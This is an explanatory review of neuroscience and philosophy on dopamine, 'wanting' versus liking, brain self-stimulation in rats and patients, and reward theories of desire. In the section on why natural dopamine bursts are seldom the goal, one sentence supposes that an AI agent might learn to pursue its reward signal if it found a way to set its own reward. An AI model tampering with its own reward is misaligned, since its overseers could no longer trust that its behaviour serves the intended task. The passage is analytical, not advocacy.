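Multiplying by a large κ would make the cues far more repellent. A negative κ would reverse the sign but also turn the worst solution into the best. Zhang and colleagues think this reversal of order is unrealistic, because when a whole family of tastes becomes good or bad, the one that was best often remains best. Adding log κ moves all three values above zero and keeps their order.

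The formula describes such a reversal better than it predicts one. Zhang and colleagues choose between the versions according to whether the sign changes, and they infer that κ is large because the animal's behavior reversed. With that much freedom to adjust the formula, a fit to one experiment is only weak support for it.

The multiplying version makes a more specific prediction about a series of cues. If one cue leads to a second and the second leads to sugar, the "wanting" of the second is κr and that of the first is γr, because κ multiplies only the reward immediately ahead. A drug that raises κ should therefore immediately increase the "wanting" of the second cue but not the first. Zhang and colleagues recorded from the ventral pallidum, which receives signals from the nucleus accumbens, in rats that had received amphetamine. The drug mainly increased firing to the second cue, which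 was also the cue that most often sent the rats to the sugar dish.

### The Dead Sea salt experiment

The clearest case of a sudden reversal comes from Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"* (Mike Robinson, not the Terry Robinson of the earlier work). They trained twelve rats with metal levers that slid out of the wall. One lever appeared with a sound, followed by a squirt of water into the rat's mouth that was about three times as salty as the sea. A lever on the opposite side came before a squirt of sugar water, and a third lever predicted nothing. The rats received the squirts whatever they did.

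The rats soon approached and nibbled the sugar lever. They turned away from the salt lever and sometimes pressed themselves against the far wall. After at least 50 pairings, the researchers injected the rats with two drugs that mimic the hormonal signals of sodium deficiency, a state none of them had ever been in. The next day the levers came out again, but no liquid followed.

The first time the salt lever appeared that day, the rats went to it and grasped, sniffed and nibbled it. They pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. They treated the sugar lever as before and still ignored the third, so the drugs had not simply made them more active. More than 80% of the rats also made positive facial reactions near the end of the salt lever's appearances, though they had always found that much salt disgusting.

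Robinson and Berridge let the rats taste the salt water again only after this. The rats now reacted positively to it about 40 times as often as on any previous day. Five days later, when their sodium levels were back to normal, the lever partly repelled them again, although they had not tasted salt water of that strength in the meantime.

If desire for a cue depended only on past reward, the lever's value would have been strongly negative on the morning of the test. A temporal-difference learner would have kept avoiding the lever until it had tasted the salt while short of sodium and found it good. Dayan and Berridge (2014) conclude in *Model-based and model-free Pavlovian reward learning* that the rats must have learned that the lever predicted a salty taste, and not just how bad the taste had been. The rats could then work out the value of that taste to a body short of sodium.

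The rats could not have learned the salt's new value from experience. The LessWrong post *Incentive learning vs dead sea salt experiment* proposes that this valuation is innate. It suggests that circuits in the hypothalamus and brainstem receive a prediction that salt is coming and assign it a positive value if the body lacks sodium. This is plausible, since an animal that had to discover the value of salt by trial and error might die first.

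The result counts against only some theories based on learned reward. In *Homeostatic Reinforcement Theory*, reward depends on bodily need, which lets a fairly ordinary reinforcement learner reproduce some effects of sodium deficiency on responses to taste. But to approach the lever before tasting anything, such a learner would still need a record that the lever predicted salt, because a single stored number for the lever cannot explain what the rats did.

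The experiment provides less evidence about dopamine. In other rats, Robinson and Berridge measured Fos, a protein that marks recently active neurons. The salt lever and the deficiency together raised Fos sharply in the ventral tegmental area and the nucleus accumbens, more than the deficiency alone. That shows which regions were active but not which ones caused the approach. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports the somewhat surprising result that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens did not reduce rodents' appetite for salt at all.

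### Dopamine's immediate effect

If dopamine produces "wanting" as well as carrying a prediction error for learning, a burst should affect what an animal does right away, not only on later occasions. Hennig, Burrell and colleagues (2026), in *Phasic dopamine drives conditioned responding beyond its role in learning*, tested this with recordings from five earlier studies. In each study, mice smelled an odor that predicted water and began to lick the spout before the water came.

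In data from the odor experiment by Qian and colleagues, mice licked more on trials when the odor set off a larger dopamine response. The correlation averaged 0.33 even on the last day of training, when the mice should have had little left to learn. Dopamine also sometimes peaked between trials, with no odor present, and licking usually increased in the following quarter of a second. This increase disappeared in mice for which a second odor signaled the extra water, so a dopamine peak does not always lead to licking.

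Correlations like these could arise even if dopamine had no direct effect on licking. A mouse that smelled the odor more clearly on some trials might have a larger dopamine response and also lick more on those trials. The best evidence against this explanation comes from an earlier experiment in which researchers silenced dopamine neurons during the odor on a random half of trials. When Hennig and colleagues simulated silencing that affected only learning, licking was the same on both kinds of trial, because what the simulated mouse learned on one trial carried over to the others. The real mice licked less on the trials with silencing than on the trials without it.

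Dopamine therefore seems to drive behavior as well as shape it through learning, as Berridge and Robinson had long argued. But it need not do so through κ. In the model by Hennig and colleagues, an ordinary prediction error drives the licking directly. Such a model also explains why mice did not lick when their dopamine neurons were stimulated during an odor that never led to water. The error depends partly on the odor's learned value, which was low.

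Other experiments have given conflicting results about how much dopamine drives animals to act. In *Phasic excitation of ventral tegmental dopamine neurons*, activating the neurons made mice start pressing a lever sooner. In *Compromised NMDA/Glutamate Receptor Expression in Dopaminergic Neurons*, mice with a genetic change that probably weakened their dopamine bursts approached reward cues as readily as normal mice. Hennig and colleagues knew of only one experiment of this kind that used random silencing, so it is an obvious one to repeat.

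### Choosing cocaine and calling it placebo

Researchers can compare what people pursue with what they say they want. Robinson and Berridge's review describes a study by the drug researcher Marian Fischman, in which experienced cocaine users pressed one of two buttons for an intravenous infusion. On one day, one button gave salt water and the other gave a dose of cocaine so low that the users felt nothing and their hearts did not detectably respond. The users said both buttons were worthless and gave only placebo, but they chose the cocaine button more often.

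When asked to reconcile the drug users' choices with their reports, Fischman replied that the users often insisted they were sampling both buttons equally. In a similar study, opioid users worked for a dose of morphine that they called placebo, but not for an actual placebo.

Robinson and Berridge take these as cases of "wanting" without conscious desire or pleasure. The choices show that the drug was controlling behavior in a way the users did not notice, but not that either button attracted them, because small doses might only have strengthened the habit of pressing one of the buttons. The morphine study concluded more narrowly that a drug can reinforce behavior without any effect the user reports.

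The users were wrong about how often they pressed each button and about what it delivered, but the mismatch doesn't show that they were wrong about everything. A person who believes that both buttons deliver salt water cannot be choosing one of them to get cocaine, at least not in the usual sense of choosing something for a reason. The users' reports are good evidence of what they believed they were doing, and their presses are good evidence of what influenced them.

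### How separate the two are

The neuroscientist Edmund Rolls doubts that wanting and liking are separate in the way Berridge and Robinson describe. Rolls (2025), in *Emotion, Motivation, Reasoning, and How Their Brain Systems Are Related*, argues that genes specify certain rewards as goals, and that this explains both why an animal works for a reward and why getting it feels good. The account is parsimonious, since a pleasure that no animal sought would have no evolutionary benefit. *Emotion, motivation, decision-making, the orbitofrontal cortex, anterior cingulate cortex, and the amygdala* applies the view to "wanting", which it describes as classically conditioned approach. A dog that salivates at Pavlov's bell does not salivate in order to get food. If approaching a lever is the same kind of response, then "wanting" and liking can occur separately while pursuing a goal and enjoying it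 remain linked.

Rolls's objection fits the salt rats well, since gnawing a metal lever looks more like a triggered response than a plan. It is harder to apply to the dopamine-depleted rats, which stopped pursuing food altogether, or to the people who said they wanted rewards less but liked them as much. Part of the dispute comes from the word "wanting," which Berridge and Robinson defined in 1998 as the process that sets off goal-directed behavior, though many of their examples are of animals drawn to cues. Under this broad definition, dopamine experiments bear directly on goals, but the evidence that "wanting" separates from liking without new learning comes mostly from experiments with cues.

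Dayan (2022), in *"Liking" as an early and editable draft of long-run affective value*, accepts that wanting and liking are separate and asks why a brain would separate them. Food ultimately matters for its nutrients, which the gut takes a long time to assess. By then, the animal may no longer be able to tell which action led to the food. Taste provides an early guess at the food's value. Dayan models this guess as a quantity φ that depends on the situation, and adds its change, φ(next) − φ(now), to the ordinary prediction error.

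Suppose φ is 1 from the moment of a sweet taste until digestion ends, and 0 otherwise. The taste then adds 1 to the learning signal, and the end of digestion subtracts 1. The total is 1 + (1 − 1) = 1 for sugar whose nutrients are worth 1, and 1 + (0 − 1) = 0 for a sweetener without calories. The taste's guess about the food's value cancels out for the same reason that the intermediate values did in the sum of prediction errors, so it speeds up learning without changing what the animal finally learns to prefer. In Dayan's simulation, food came on only 30% of trials and its benefit arrived ten steps later. The learner learned the value of the starting situation much faster with the guess than without it.

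On this account, liking and "wanting" agree as long as taste predicts nutrition well, and when they disagree, the animal should follow the nutrients. Dayan cites experiments in which rats lick one liquid while a tube delivers another straight to the stomach. These suggest that what reaches the stomach matters more for overeating than taste does. If Dayan is right, inferring an animal's goal from its pleasure would be a mistake similar to inferring it from a dopamine burst, because both would be signals that help the animal learn what to pursue.

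### What "wanting" says about a goal

If a cue has incentive salience for an animal, we can expect the animal to notice it, approach it and often work for the reward that comes with it. This does not show that the animal expects to enjoy the reward, or that the reward is a goal the animal acts for. By the usual test, the reward is a goal if the action depends on both the reward's current value to the animal and the animal's belief that the action will produce it.

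The salt rats pass the first part of this test, because their behavior changed as soon as salt became worth having. There is no sign that they pass the second. The lever was not salty, pressing it had never produced salt, and the squirts had always come whether or not the rats pressed it. Dayan and Berridge think the rats would probably keep approaching the lever even if it meant they got less sugar. So the rats knew what the lever predicted and were drawn to it because they needed salt, but it would be a stretch to say they nibbled it to get salt.

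## Whether animals pursue the dopamine signal itself

If a reward signal were an animal's goal, the animal should work for the signal even when no food or water comes with it. Rats do something very like this. In the early 1950s, the psychologist James Olds, working at McGill University, gave a rat a brief shock through an electrode in its brain whenever it went to one corner of a box, to see whether it would seek or avoid the stimulation. The electrode had missed its intended target, and the rat kept going back to the corner. According to Olds's account, quoted in *James Olds* (Thompson, 1999), within five minutes he could lead the rat to a different corner by giving it a shock for each step in that direction.

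Olds and Peter Milner published the discovery as *Positive reinforcement produced by electrical stimulation of septal area* (1954). The first rat that could stimulate itself by pressing a lever learned to do so in two to five minutes and then pressed about once every five seconds. In another test, a rat that had not eaten for 24 hours was put on a T-shaped track with food at the end of both arms and received stimulation halfway down the right arm. It learned to go to that point and always stopped there, without going on to the food.

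Critics objected that the current might be forcing the rats to move, as a seizure would. Olds replied by showing that rats learn mazes for stimulation much as hungry rats learn them for food. A harder problem is that an electrode activates every kind of neuron near its tip. *Dopamine neurons do not constitute an obligatory stage* argues that the pursuit of brain stimulation does not require dopamine neurons, so Olds's rats may not have been working for dopamine.

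Optogenetics largely removes this doubt, because the light activates only chosen neurons. In *Optogenetic Mimicry of the Transient Activation of Dopamine Neurons by Natural Reward*, Kim, Baratta and colleagues (2012) gave mice a fifth-of-a-second pulse of light after each nose poke into a port. The pulse was about as long as the burst of firing that follows a natural reward. Six mice learned to poke for it. The researchers then required more pokes for each new pulse, and each mouse's maximum for one pulse averaged between 4 and 20 pokes. An earlier group had found that longer stimulation did not reinforce behavior on its own, but Kim and colleagues point out that those mice had just stopped getting food for the same response, which could have hidden a modest effect.

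Pascoli, Terrier and colleagues (2015) found in *Sufficiency of Mesolimbic Dopamine Neuron Stimulation for the Progression to Addiction* that some mice keep stimulating their dopamine neurons even when it hurts. In a recent version of the experiment by Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), *Superior colliculus modulates the compulsion in a model of addiction with foot-shock*, three nose pokes earned three seconds of stimulation, and every third stimulation came with a foot shock. Some mice soon cut back, while others carried on.

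An animal that keeps working for stimulation despite pain may be less deterred by the pain rather than more attracted to the stimulation. In a separate test that required more and more effort to get the stimulation, the persistent mice and the others had worked about equally hard. The two groups differed in the superior colliculus, a midbrain region involved in defensive reactions, where neurons responded less to the shock in the persistent mice. Suppressing these neurons made the other mice more persistent.

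### Two explanations of a lever press

The stimulation may just reinforce the press. In that case the burst acts like a prediction error and strengthens whatever the animal has just done, so the animal does it again in the same situation, without needing to expect anything. The stimulation may instead be a goal, but only if the animal has learned that pressing produces it, represents it as worth having, and presses in order to get it.

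Most of the striking facts about self-stimulation fit both explanations. The hungry rat may have stopped halfway along the arm because it preferred stimulation to food, or because each stimulation reinforced stopping there. When Olds switched off the current after half an hour, the rat pressed about seven more times and went to sleep. A single free shock started it pressing again. The rat may have noticed that the lever no longer worked, but a fast reinforcement learner would also give up after a few failures, and the free shock may have restored the conditions in which pressing had produced stimulation. Not all animals stop so quickly. The mice that Kim and colleagues trained were still poking at a raised rate in the first few days after the light stopped working.

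Animals' ability to adjust to changes also does not settle whether they pursue the dopamine signal itself. In *Operant Self-Stimulation of Dopamine Neurons in the Substantia Nigra*, three mice switched levers after the experimenters swapped the active and inactive levers. A learner that only strengthens reinforced actions would do the same after some practice.

### Stimulation at two speeds

A better test is whether a cue for the stimulation can influence what the animal does. Psychologists distinguish two kinds of influence. A cue with general value makes an animal work harder for any reward. A cue with specific value favors the action that earns the reward it predicts, so a tone that predicts food would favor a lever for food over a lever for water. An animal can show the specific effect only if it has connected both the cue and the action with the same outcome. Stimulation that only strengthens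 the action wouldn't produce it.

In *Cognitive representations of intracranial self-stimulation of midbrain dopamine neurons*, Millard and colleagues (2024) compared stimulation at 20 and 50 pulses a second. The slower rate approximates a natural prediction error.

| | 20 Hz | 50 Hz |
|---|---|---|
| Self-stimulation | only while every response earned a stimulation | robust |
| How the animals represented the stimulation | gave cues neither general nor specific value | as a specific reward that motivated behavior |

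So animals can learn to work for the stimulation, but in this experiment a signal of roughly natural strength was not enough. The difference came from how fast the dopamine neurons fired, not from the number of impulses. Twenty impulses take 1 second at 20 Hz and 0.4 seconds at 50 Hz, and the two rates affect dopamine release differently in the regions the neurons supply.

The boundary is probably not a fixed frequency. Yang and colleagues also used 20 Hz, and their mice learned to poke three times for each stimulation, although each one lasted three seconds and came with a light.

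The light may have mattered a good deal. Wolff and Saunders (2024), in *Sensory Cues Potentiate VTA Dopamine Mediated Reinforcement*, gave rats one second of 20 Hz laser stimulation for each nose poke. Only some of the rats also got a light and a tone. The rats without these cues still poked more than a comparison group whose neurons did not respond to the laser. But the rats with cues learned faster than those without and poked more than twice as often, in some cases thousands of times in an hour. They also often poked again while the laser was still on, when further pokes earned nothing.

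Wolff and Saunders then removed the stimulation and the cues together. The rats that had been getting cues still poked more than the others, but their rate dropped further from its earlier level, which suggests that the cue had become part of what kept them poking. Wolff and Saunders conclude that dopamine has some basic value as a reinforcer and also serves as a teaching signal about the events around it. They could not remove every cue, because a rat can feel itself poking.

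Their result for the rats without cues agrees with the 20-Hz finding by Millard and colleagues, because every poke earned a stimulation. It is harder to reconcile with a 2023 experiment by Fraser and colleagues, which Wolff and Saunders summarize. In that experiment, rats completed a chain of actions to stimulate dopamine neurons in the ventral tegmental area but not to stimulate those in the substantia nigra, although they worked about equally for both when a single action was enough. So it matters which neurons the experimenter stimulates, as well as how fast they fire.

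### Learning about a cue without valuing it

An animal can still learn from a dopamine burst that it did not work for. Sharpe and colleagues showed this in *Dopamine transients do not act as model-free prediction errors during associative learning*. In their first experiment, rats learned that one neutral cue, A, came before another, X. The researchers then presented A together with a new cue, C, followed by X as before. Because A already predicted X, the rats should not have learned about C, an effect called blocking. But as X began, the researchers stimulated the rats' dopamine neurons for one second at 20 Hz. On other trials, they presented A with a different new cue, D, and delivered the stimulation two or three minutes after X ended. Finally, the rats learned that X predicted sugar pellets.

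The first test was whether a rat goes to the food port when C comes on, which shows that it expects food. The second was whether it presses a lever that only turns C on, which shows that it values C itself. Animals usually keep pressing for such a cue even when they no longer value the reward it predicts, so lever pressing measures a value that does not depend on expecting the reward.

| Cue | What came with or after it in training | Visits to the food port | Presses to turn the cue on |
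|---|---|---|---|
| C | X, with stimulation as X began | more than for D | few |
| D | X, with stimulation minutes later | few | few |
| X | sugar pellets | many | more than for D |

The stimulated rats had learned that C led to X, and so to food, but they did not value C. Yet when the researchers later gave the same rats a lever that stimulated the same neurons, the rats pressed it.

C had come before only eight stimulations, so the rats might have needed more pairings to value it. But in another experiment, a cue came before 280 stimulations, and the stimulated rats still pressed for it no more than the comparison rats did. Each group had only six rats, which makes a small effect easy to miss.

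The remaining experiment is more persuasive because added value and better learning should have had opposite effects. Rats exposed to two neutral cues in sequence too many times start to treat the second cue as a different event when it follows the first. If they later learn that the second cue alone predicts food, the first cue no longer makes them expect food. Twelve stimulations produced the same effect in rats given only a normal amount of training. If the stimulation had given the first cue value, these rats should have gone to the food port more, but they went less.

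Newer work supports the same conclusion. In *Dopamine and learning*, Piquet, Tensaouti and Parkes (2025) discuss a study that found that dopamine drives learning by creating a prediction error, not simply by making the reward seem better. In experiments led by Weixing Pan, dopamine stimulation at the time of a reward could reinforce reward-seeking, but stimulation in place of a cue did not start it. If a dopamine burst were itself attractive, one might expect it to start reward-seeking at least as well as a cue does.

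Sharpe and colleagues see no contradiction between their results and self-stimulation. When a burst is brief and arrives with a new event, the animal learns about the event. Stimulation that lasts longer, or that comes with no obvious event to learn about, can produce something that deserves to be called value. They mention other work in which animals did press for a cue after researchers had paired it directly with stimulation many times.

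### Heath's patients

From the 1950s, the psychiatrist Robert Heath implanted electrodes in patients' brains at Tulane University in New Orleans and let some of them stimulate themselves. These cases are poor evidence, even though people, unlike rats, can say why they are pressing a button. The way Heath obtained the evidence was also unethical.

The best-known patient, B-19, was a 24-year-old man whom Heath was treating for depression. Heath was also trying to rid him of his attraction to men, which is not an illness. Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain* reports about 1,500 stimulations in a three-hour session, while Gizmodo reports 850. Heath reported that B-19 felt pleasure, alertness and warmth, and that he protested vigorously when the session ended. The BBC's *The science of addiction* instead reports that he kept pressing but expressed no delight, and that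 Heath wondered whether B-19 was poor at expressing his feelings.

Heath's earlier paper, *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, concluded from two other patients that people will stimulate themselves at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. This resembles "wanting" without liking, but a patient might also press a button out of curiosity, for relief, or because his doctor had given it to him. The electrodes also did not selectively stimulate dopamine neurons.

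*The Medial Septum as a Potential Target for Treating Brain Disorders* notes that Heath's group had little experience implanting electrodes, that complications such as infections and seizures were frequent at first, and that the results for patients with schizophrenia were not good. In a 1963 experiment, the group gave a man with electrodes in eight brain structures a lever and a button, and varied which "rewarding" or "aversive" electrode each activated. *When “altering brain function” becomes “mind control”* uses this experiment as a clear example of mind control. Researchers had already used such electrodes to control animals' behavior.

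### Patients who take too much dopamine medication

Parkinson's disease provides better evidence about people. Doctors treat it with levodopa, which the brain converts into dopamine, or with drugs that imitate dopamine. A minority of patients develop dopamine dysregulation syndrome and take far more than they need to control their movements, sometimes even though the extra doses cause severe involuntary movements. Some hoard the drugs. *Neuropsychological aspects of impulse control disorders in Parkinson’s disease* gives prevalence estimates ranging from 2.2% to 10.4% of patients. *Impulsive and Compulsive Behaviors in Parkinson’s Disease* cites 15 of 364 patients at a British clinic and 7 of 202 at an Italian one. The true figure is uncertain because specialist clinics do not see a typical mix of patients, and patients are often too embarrassed to mention the problem.

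These patients clearly pursue their medication. They ask for higher doses, obtain extra supplies and plan ahead. Fischman's cocaine users had no reason to do this, because they thought both of their buttons gave placebo. But why the patients want the medication is less clear. In *Dopamine Dysregulation Syndrome and Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus*, patients say they take extra doses to avoid the anxiety, low mood or fear that comes when the drug wears off. On that account, the drug is a means to their goal of relief.

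Relief probably isn't the whole explanation. Robinson and Berridge note that, even while medicated, patients who crave levodopa "want" it more than other patients do but don't like it more. Such a patient may sincerely say they take a dose for relief and still be drawn to it when they have nothing to relieve. Either way, the syndrome does not show that people pursue prediction errors, because a dose raises dopamine for much longer than a natural burst does.

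### Why natural bursts are seldom the goal

The stimulation that animals come to pursue is usually stronger or longer than a natural burst, and it results directly from something the animal does. The animal must also be able to detect the stimulation, which seems easy, at least when the stimulation is artificial. In *Optoception*, mice learned to use stimulation of several brain areas as a cue, including stimulation that they would not press a lever to get. An animal can therefore notice an event in its own brain without wanting it, so animals must have some reason to pursue stimulation at 50 Hz beyond being able to notice it.

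A natural burst has few of these features. It is short, and as Wolff and Saunders point out, dopamine neurons never fire in isolation in ordinary life. A burst comes with the sight, smell or taste of something, and experiments by Sharpe and colleagues suggest that the animal then learns about that thing. The natural burst also shrinks as the reward becomes predictable, whereas a laser can drive the neurons directly each time the animal presses. In mice the natural burst usually does not disappear, and *Striatal Dopamine Signals and Reward Learning* (Bech, Crochet and colleagues, 2023) suggests that this may be because mice are worse than monkeys at judging time or had less training.

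Outside the laboratory, an animal also has no lever that produces the dopamine burst without the food. Self-stimulation provides one, which makes the reward signal itself an outcome the animal can learn to work for, much as an AI agent might if it discovered a way to set its own reward. But a rat that presses for 50-Hz stimulation learned to do so from the stimulation, so its pressing is not evidence that it was pursuing dopamine when it used to press for food.

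## Defining desire by the reward system

A rat's dopamine system might determine what the rat wants, even if the rat never presses a lever for the sake of dopamine. The philosopher Timothy Schroeder proposed roughly this in *Three Faces of Desire* (2004), and Arpaly and Schroeder developed the idea in *In Praise of Desire* (2014). According to their reward theory, to desire something for its own sake is to have a reward system that treats it as a reward. If they are right, a neuroscientist who knew which events drive an animal's reward learning would know what the animal desires.

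In the technical sense used here, something is a reward for an animal if representing it, by perceiving or thinking of it, triggers reward-based learning. Pober (2024), in *The Revised Reward Theory of Desire*, retells an example in which Juan, an inexperienced dancer, matches his partner's step and she smiles. If Juan's brain responds with a positive learning signal, then the smile was a reward and he desired it, though probably as a sign of his partner's approval, which he desires for its own sake.

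Juan desires approval, not dopamine. The learning signal makes his state a desire, and what he represents determines what he desires. He would desire dopamine only if representing dopamine triggered the signal, and most animals presumably don't represent dopamine. A laser that directly activates a rat's dopamine neurons bypasses representations, so it can cause learning without satisfying any desire the rat already had.

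Juan also has the desire while he is asleep. For Schroeder, to desire something is to be organized so that representations of it, if they occur, help produce reward signals. Pober compares the desire to a light bulb, which is there whether or not a switch has turned it on.

### The argument and three test cases

The case for the theory has four premises:

1. Desire has three familiar marks. People try to get what they desire, they enjoy getting it, and getting it rewards them.
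2. People can desire something without being moved to pursue it, or without enjoying it.
3. One natural kind underlies all three marks.
4. That natural kind is the reward system's treatment of something as a reward.

A natural kind is a category whose nature we discover rather than stipulate. People could recognize water long before chemists discovered that it is H₂O. If desire is also a natural kind, its familiar signs help us identify it but do not define it.

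Galen Strawson's Weather Watchers are a standard example of desire without motivation. Smithies, in *A Hedonic Theory of Desire*, describes them as intelligent creatures rooted to the ground, deeply interested in the weather and incapable of any behavior. It seems that one could want the sun to come out. A defender of the view that desires are dispositions to act could say that a paralyzed person still has the disposition and merely can't exercise it. It is harder to say this of the Weather Watchers, who never had the ability to act. Tan, in *Can machines have desires?*, objects that if they had the disposition anyway, people would be disposed to levitate too.

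Whether the reward theory does better depends on whether sunshine drives any learning in the Weather Watchers, which Strawson left open. They have no actions to reinforce, but reward signals can also change perception. Tan cites an experiment in which rats heard a tone and then received stimulation of the ventral tegmental area. Their auditory cortex reorganized to process that frequency better, unless the experimenters blocked its dopamine receptors. A Weather Watcher could similarly become better at noticing signs of sun. It would then have a desire but no goal, since it has no actions to select.

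Severe Parkinson's disease is a real case that is harder for the theory to explain. Arpaly and Schroeder point out that patients lose the motivation to act, as one would expect if desires belonged to the dopamine system. *Understanding disrupted motivation in Parkinson's disease through a value-based decision-making lens* (Le Heron, Morris and Manohar, 2025) confirms that apathy seriously affects many patients' lives and links it to brain systems for goal-directed behavior. However, apathetic patients still enjoy sweet tastes, whereas one would expect pleasure to fade along with motivation if one mechanism were behind both.

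Schroeder can reply that the reward system is only one normal cause of pleasure. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), he needs to separate pleasure from reward anyway, because the philosopher Carolyn Morillo identified dopamine release with pleasure itself. But the less pleasure depends on the reward system, the weaker the case that a single kind explains all three marks.

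A patient who had lost every dopamine neuron might still say she wants her daughter to visit. If nothing she represents can produce a reward signal, the theory implies that she wants nothing. Richard Holton, reviewing *In Praise of Desire* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, suggests it may be more natural to say that every desire needs dopamine to lead to action, but not every desire is located in the dopamine system. The loss of motivation seen in the disease fits this description equally well.

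The reward theory implies that a creature that never learns by reward has no desires, even if it acts and feels. An insect that eats the leaves of one plant species can manage with fixed tastes. A cleverer version might plan routes to its leaves, enjoy them and be distressed when they run out, but under the theory it would not want them, because nothing ever reinforces its behavior. A defender can answer that the creature has something that only resembles desire, just as a clear, drinkable liquid with a different chemistry would only resemble water.

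| Case | Desire as a disposition to act | Desire as a disposition to feel pleasure | Reward theory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weather Watcher hoping for sun | no desire | desire | desire, if sunshine drives learning |
| Patient with no dopamine neurons | desire weakened, or intact but blocked | desire, if the thought still pleases | no desire |
| Planner that never learns by reward | desire | desire | no desire |

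The comparison with water works only if there is a single kind to find. Jade turned out to be two different minerals, and Pober notes that some philosophers would drop a psychological term from science if it also turned out to cover more than one kind. Dopamine signals vary enough that they may not form a single kind. Some track movement or threat, and some respond to neutral cues. It would be odd to conclude that the rats Costa and colleagues tested desired neutral cues. A reward theorist can say that the responses to neutral cues were not reward signals, but must then explain what makes a signal a reward signal without simply pointing to dopamine.

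A review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews objects to the step from reward to desire in Schroeder's earlier book. The step may depend on an ambiguous word. In ordinary English, to reward people is to give them something they want, while in psychology a reward is whatever reinforces behavior. If the two meanings are the same, a theory of reinforcement also reveals what desire is. But people usually think a reward works by leading someone to expect more of the same for similar behavior, whereas reinforcement needs no expectation or awareness.

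The reviewer also questions Schroeder's account of hunger. The appeal of food changes with appetite, but Schroeder holds that intrinsic desires are stable, so he concludes that people desire food only as a means. Their intrinsic desire is to keep blood sugar, salt and so on near certain levels. The reviewer finds it a stretch to say that this is all a hungry child wants when reaching for a roll. Schroeder's account also replaces the rewarded outcome with something closer to the biological function of eating, although his theory was supposed to tell us whether the child is after the outcome or the function.

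### Does an addict desire the drug?

Arpaly and Schroeder use their theory to explain praise and blame, but addiction is a difficult case. They imagine a parent who leaves infant children in a freezing car overnight to take cocaine. Most people would condemn this parent, but perhaps slightly less harshly than one who left the children to watch a football match. Yet if cocaine strengthens desires through the reward system, the addicted parent seems to want the drug more than the children's safety, and so to be at least as bad as the parent who went to the match.

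They reply that the addict wants the drug less than it appears, because some of the behavior is habit and some comes from a reward system that overestimates how rewarding the drug will be. Holton doubts both explanations. He notes that making people aware of a tic is the best way to stop it, but awareness alone does little for addiction. He also thinks an intense craving looks like exactly what one would expect from a strong, unsatisfied desire.

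Holton and Berridge (2013), in *Addiction Between Compulsion and Choice*, argue that addicts have an intrinsic desire for the drug itself rather than a mistaken expectation about it. They rely on an experiment by Cindy Wyvell, who taught rats to press a lever for sugar and, separately, that a sound meant free sugar. Some rats then received amphetamine directly into the brain, which raised their dopamine. When the lever was available without the sound, these rats pressed no more than the others. When the sound came on, they pressed more than four times as often as before, and over 50% more than undrugged rats that heard it. The extra pressing stopped when the sound ended.

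If amphetamine had made the rats believe that sugar was better than it was, they should have pressed more without the sound too. So the experiment is good evidence against a stable false belief. It is weaker evidence against a prediction that the reward system makes anew at each cue, because dopamine might amplify that prediction for as long as the cue lasts. Pober asks whether such an amplified prediction could itself be a desire.

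### From received to expected reward

Pober accepts that desires are states of the reward system but thinks Arpaly and Schroeder chose the wrong state. The system registers both the reward it is receiving and the reward it expects, which correspond roughly to r and V in temporal-difference learning. Pober identifies desires with the state that registers expected reward, whereas the original theory uses the one that registers received reward.

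In Pober's examples, the thought of frog legs disgusts Marge, but she tries them out of politeness and loves them. Homer remembers loving Milky Way bars as a child, and his mouth waters as he unwraps one, but he finds it far too sweet. A strong reward is represented as 1 and no reward as 0.

| | Expected reward | Received reward | Error | Desired it beforehand? Original theory | Pober's theory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
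| Marge and the frog legs | 0 | 1 | +1 | yes | no |
| Homer and the Milky Way | 1 | 0 | −1 | no | yes |

Pober's verdicts are the intuitive ones, but Arpaly and Schroeder could reply that Marge had always desired things that taste like chicken and didn't know that frog legs do. Similarly, Homer would have desired a certain taste and been wrong about where to find it. Pober grants that this is possible, but these seem to be different desires from the ones we would naturally ascribe to Marge and Homer.

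His main argument is about timing. Desires move people to get things, so they have to be active before people get those things. Received reward arrives too late for this, but expected reward rises as soon as a cue appears, when the person is about to act. This shows that expected reward is closer to action, but I would not call the argument decisive, because a lasting desire could cause the expectation, which then causes the action.

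Arpaly and Schroeder had already rejected Pober's option because predictions can be true or false and desires cannot. Pober answers that a belief and a desire can have the same content, such as that it will be sunny in Boston tomorrow, but differ in what one should do with them. If it rains, one should give up the belief, whereas someone with a weather machine should use the machine to satisfy the desire. By this test, expected reward looks rather like a belief, because temporal-difference learning lowers the prediction when a predicted reward fails to arrive. But the prediction also guides action, as a desire would, so it may not fit neatly into either category.

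If a drug makes the reward system expect too much reward, then on Pober's theory the addict's desire for the drug is as strong as that inflated expectation. The revision therefore rules out excusing addicts on the grounds that the expectation isn't desire, though there may be other reasons to blame them less.

### Desires one would rather not have

Some desires seem alien to the person who has them. A patient with Parkinson's disease may crave extra levodopa and wish the craving would go away. The reward system may respond to the drug as it does to things the patient is glad to want, so the theory has no obvious way to classify the craving as less the patient's own. Many philosophers would add a test, such as whether the person wants to have the desire or would have it if fully rational.

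Arpaly and Schroeder have a good reason to leave such tests out. Mark Twain's Huckleberry Finn protects Jim from slave-catchers even though he considers Jim someone else's property. Arpaly and Schroeder hold that Huck deserves praise because he acts from a desire that people be treated with respect. A test that counted only the desires Huck approves of might exclude this one, which is his best. The drawback of leaving such tests out is that the craving for levodopa also counts as fully the patient's own.

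Holton's review suggests that there may be two kinds of intrinsic desire, one produced by reward learning and the other by judgments about what is best. The second kind could explain how people control their cravings. Holton also objects that the theory is a sort of egoism, because it implies that a reward for the agent drives every action. I think Holton confuses the reward signal with what the agent desires. A parent whose reward system responds to a child's recovery desires the recovery rather than the reward signal. But Holton may still be right that some judgments about what is best motivate people without reward learning.

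### Pleasure and action as rivals

Smithies instead defines desiring something as feeling pleasure in imagining it, or being disposed to. This account fits both the Weather Watchers and Warren Quinn's "Radioman", who turns on every radio he sees without enjoying it or seeing any point in it. Radioman has a disposition to act but apparently no desire. The reward theory gives the same result as long as turning on radios produces no reward signal in him. If it did, the theory would imply that he desired to turn them on, however pointless it still seemed to him.

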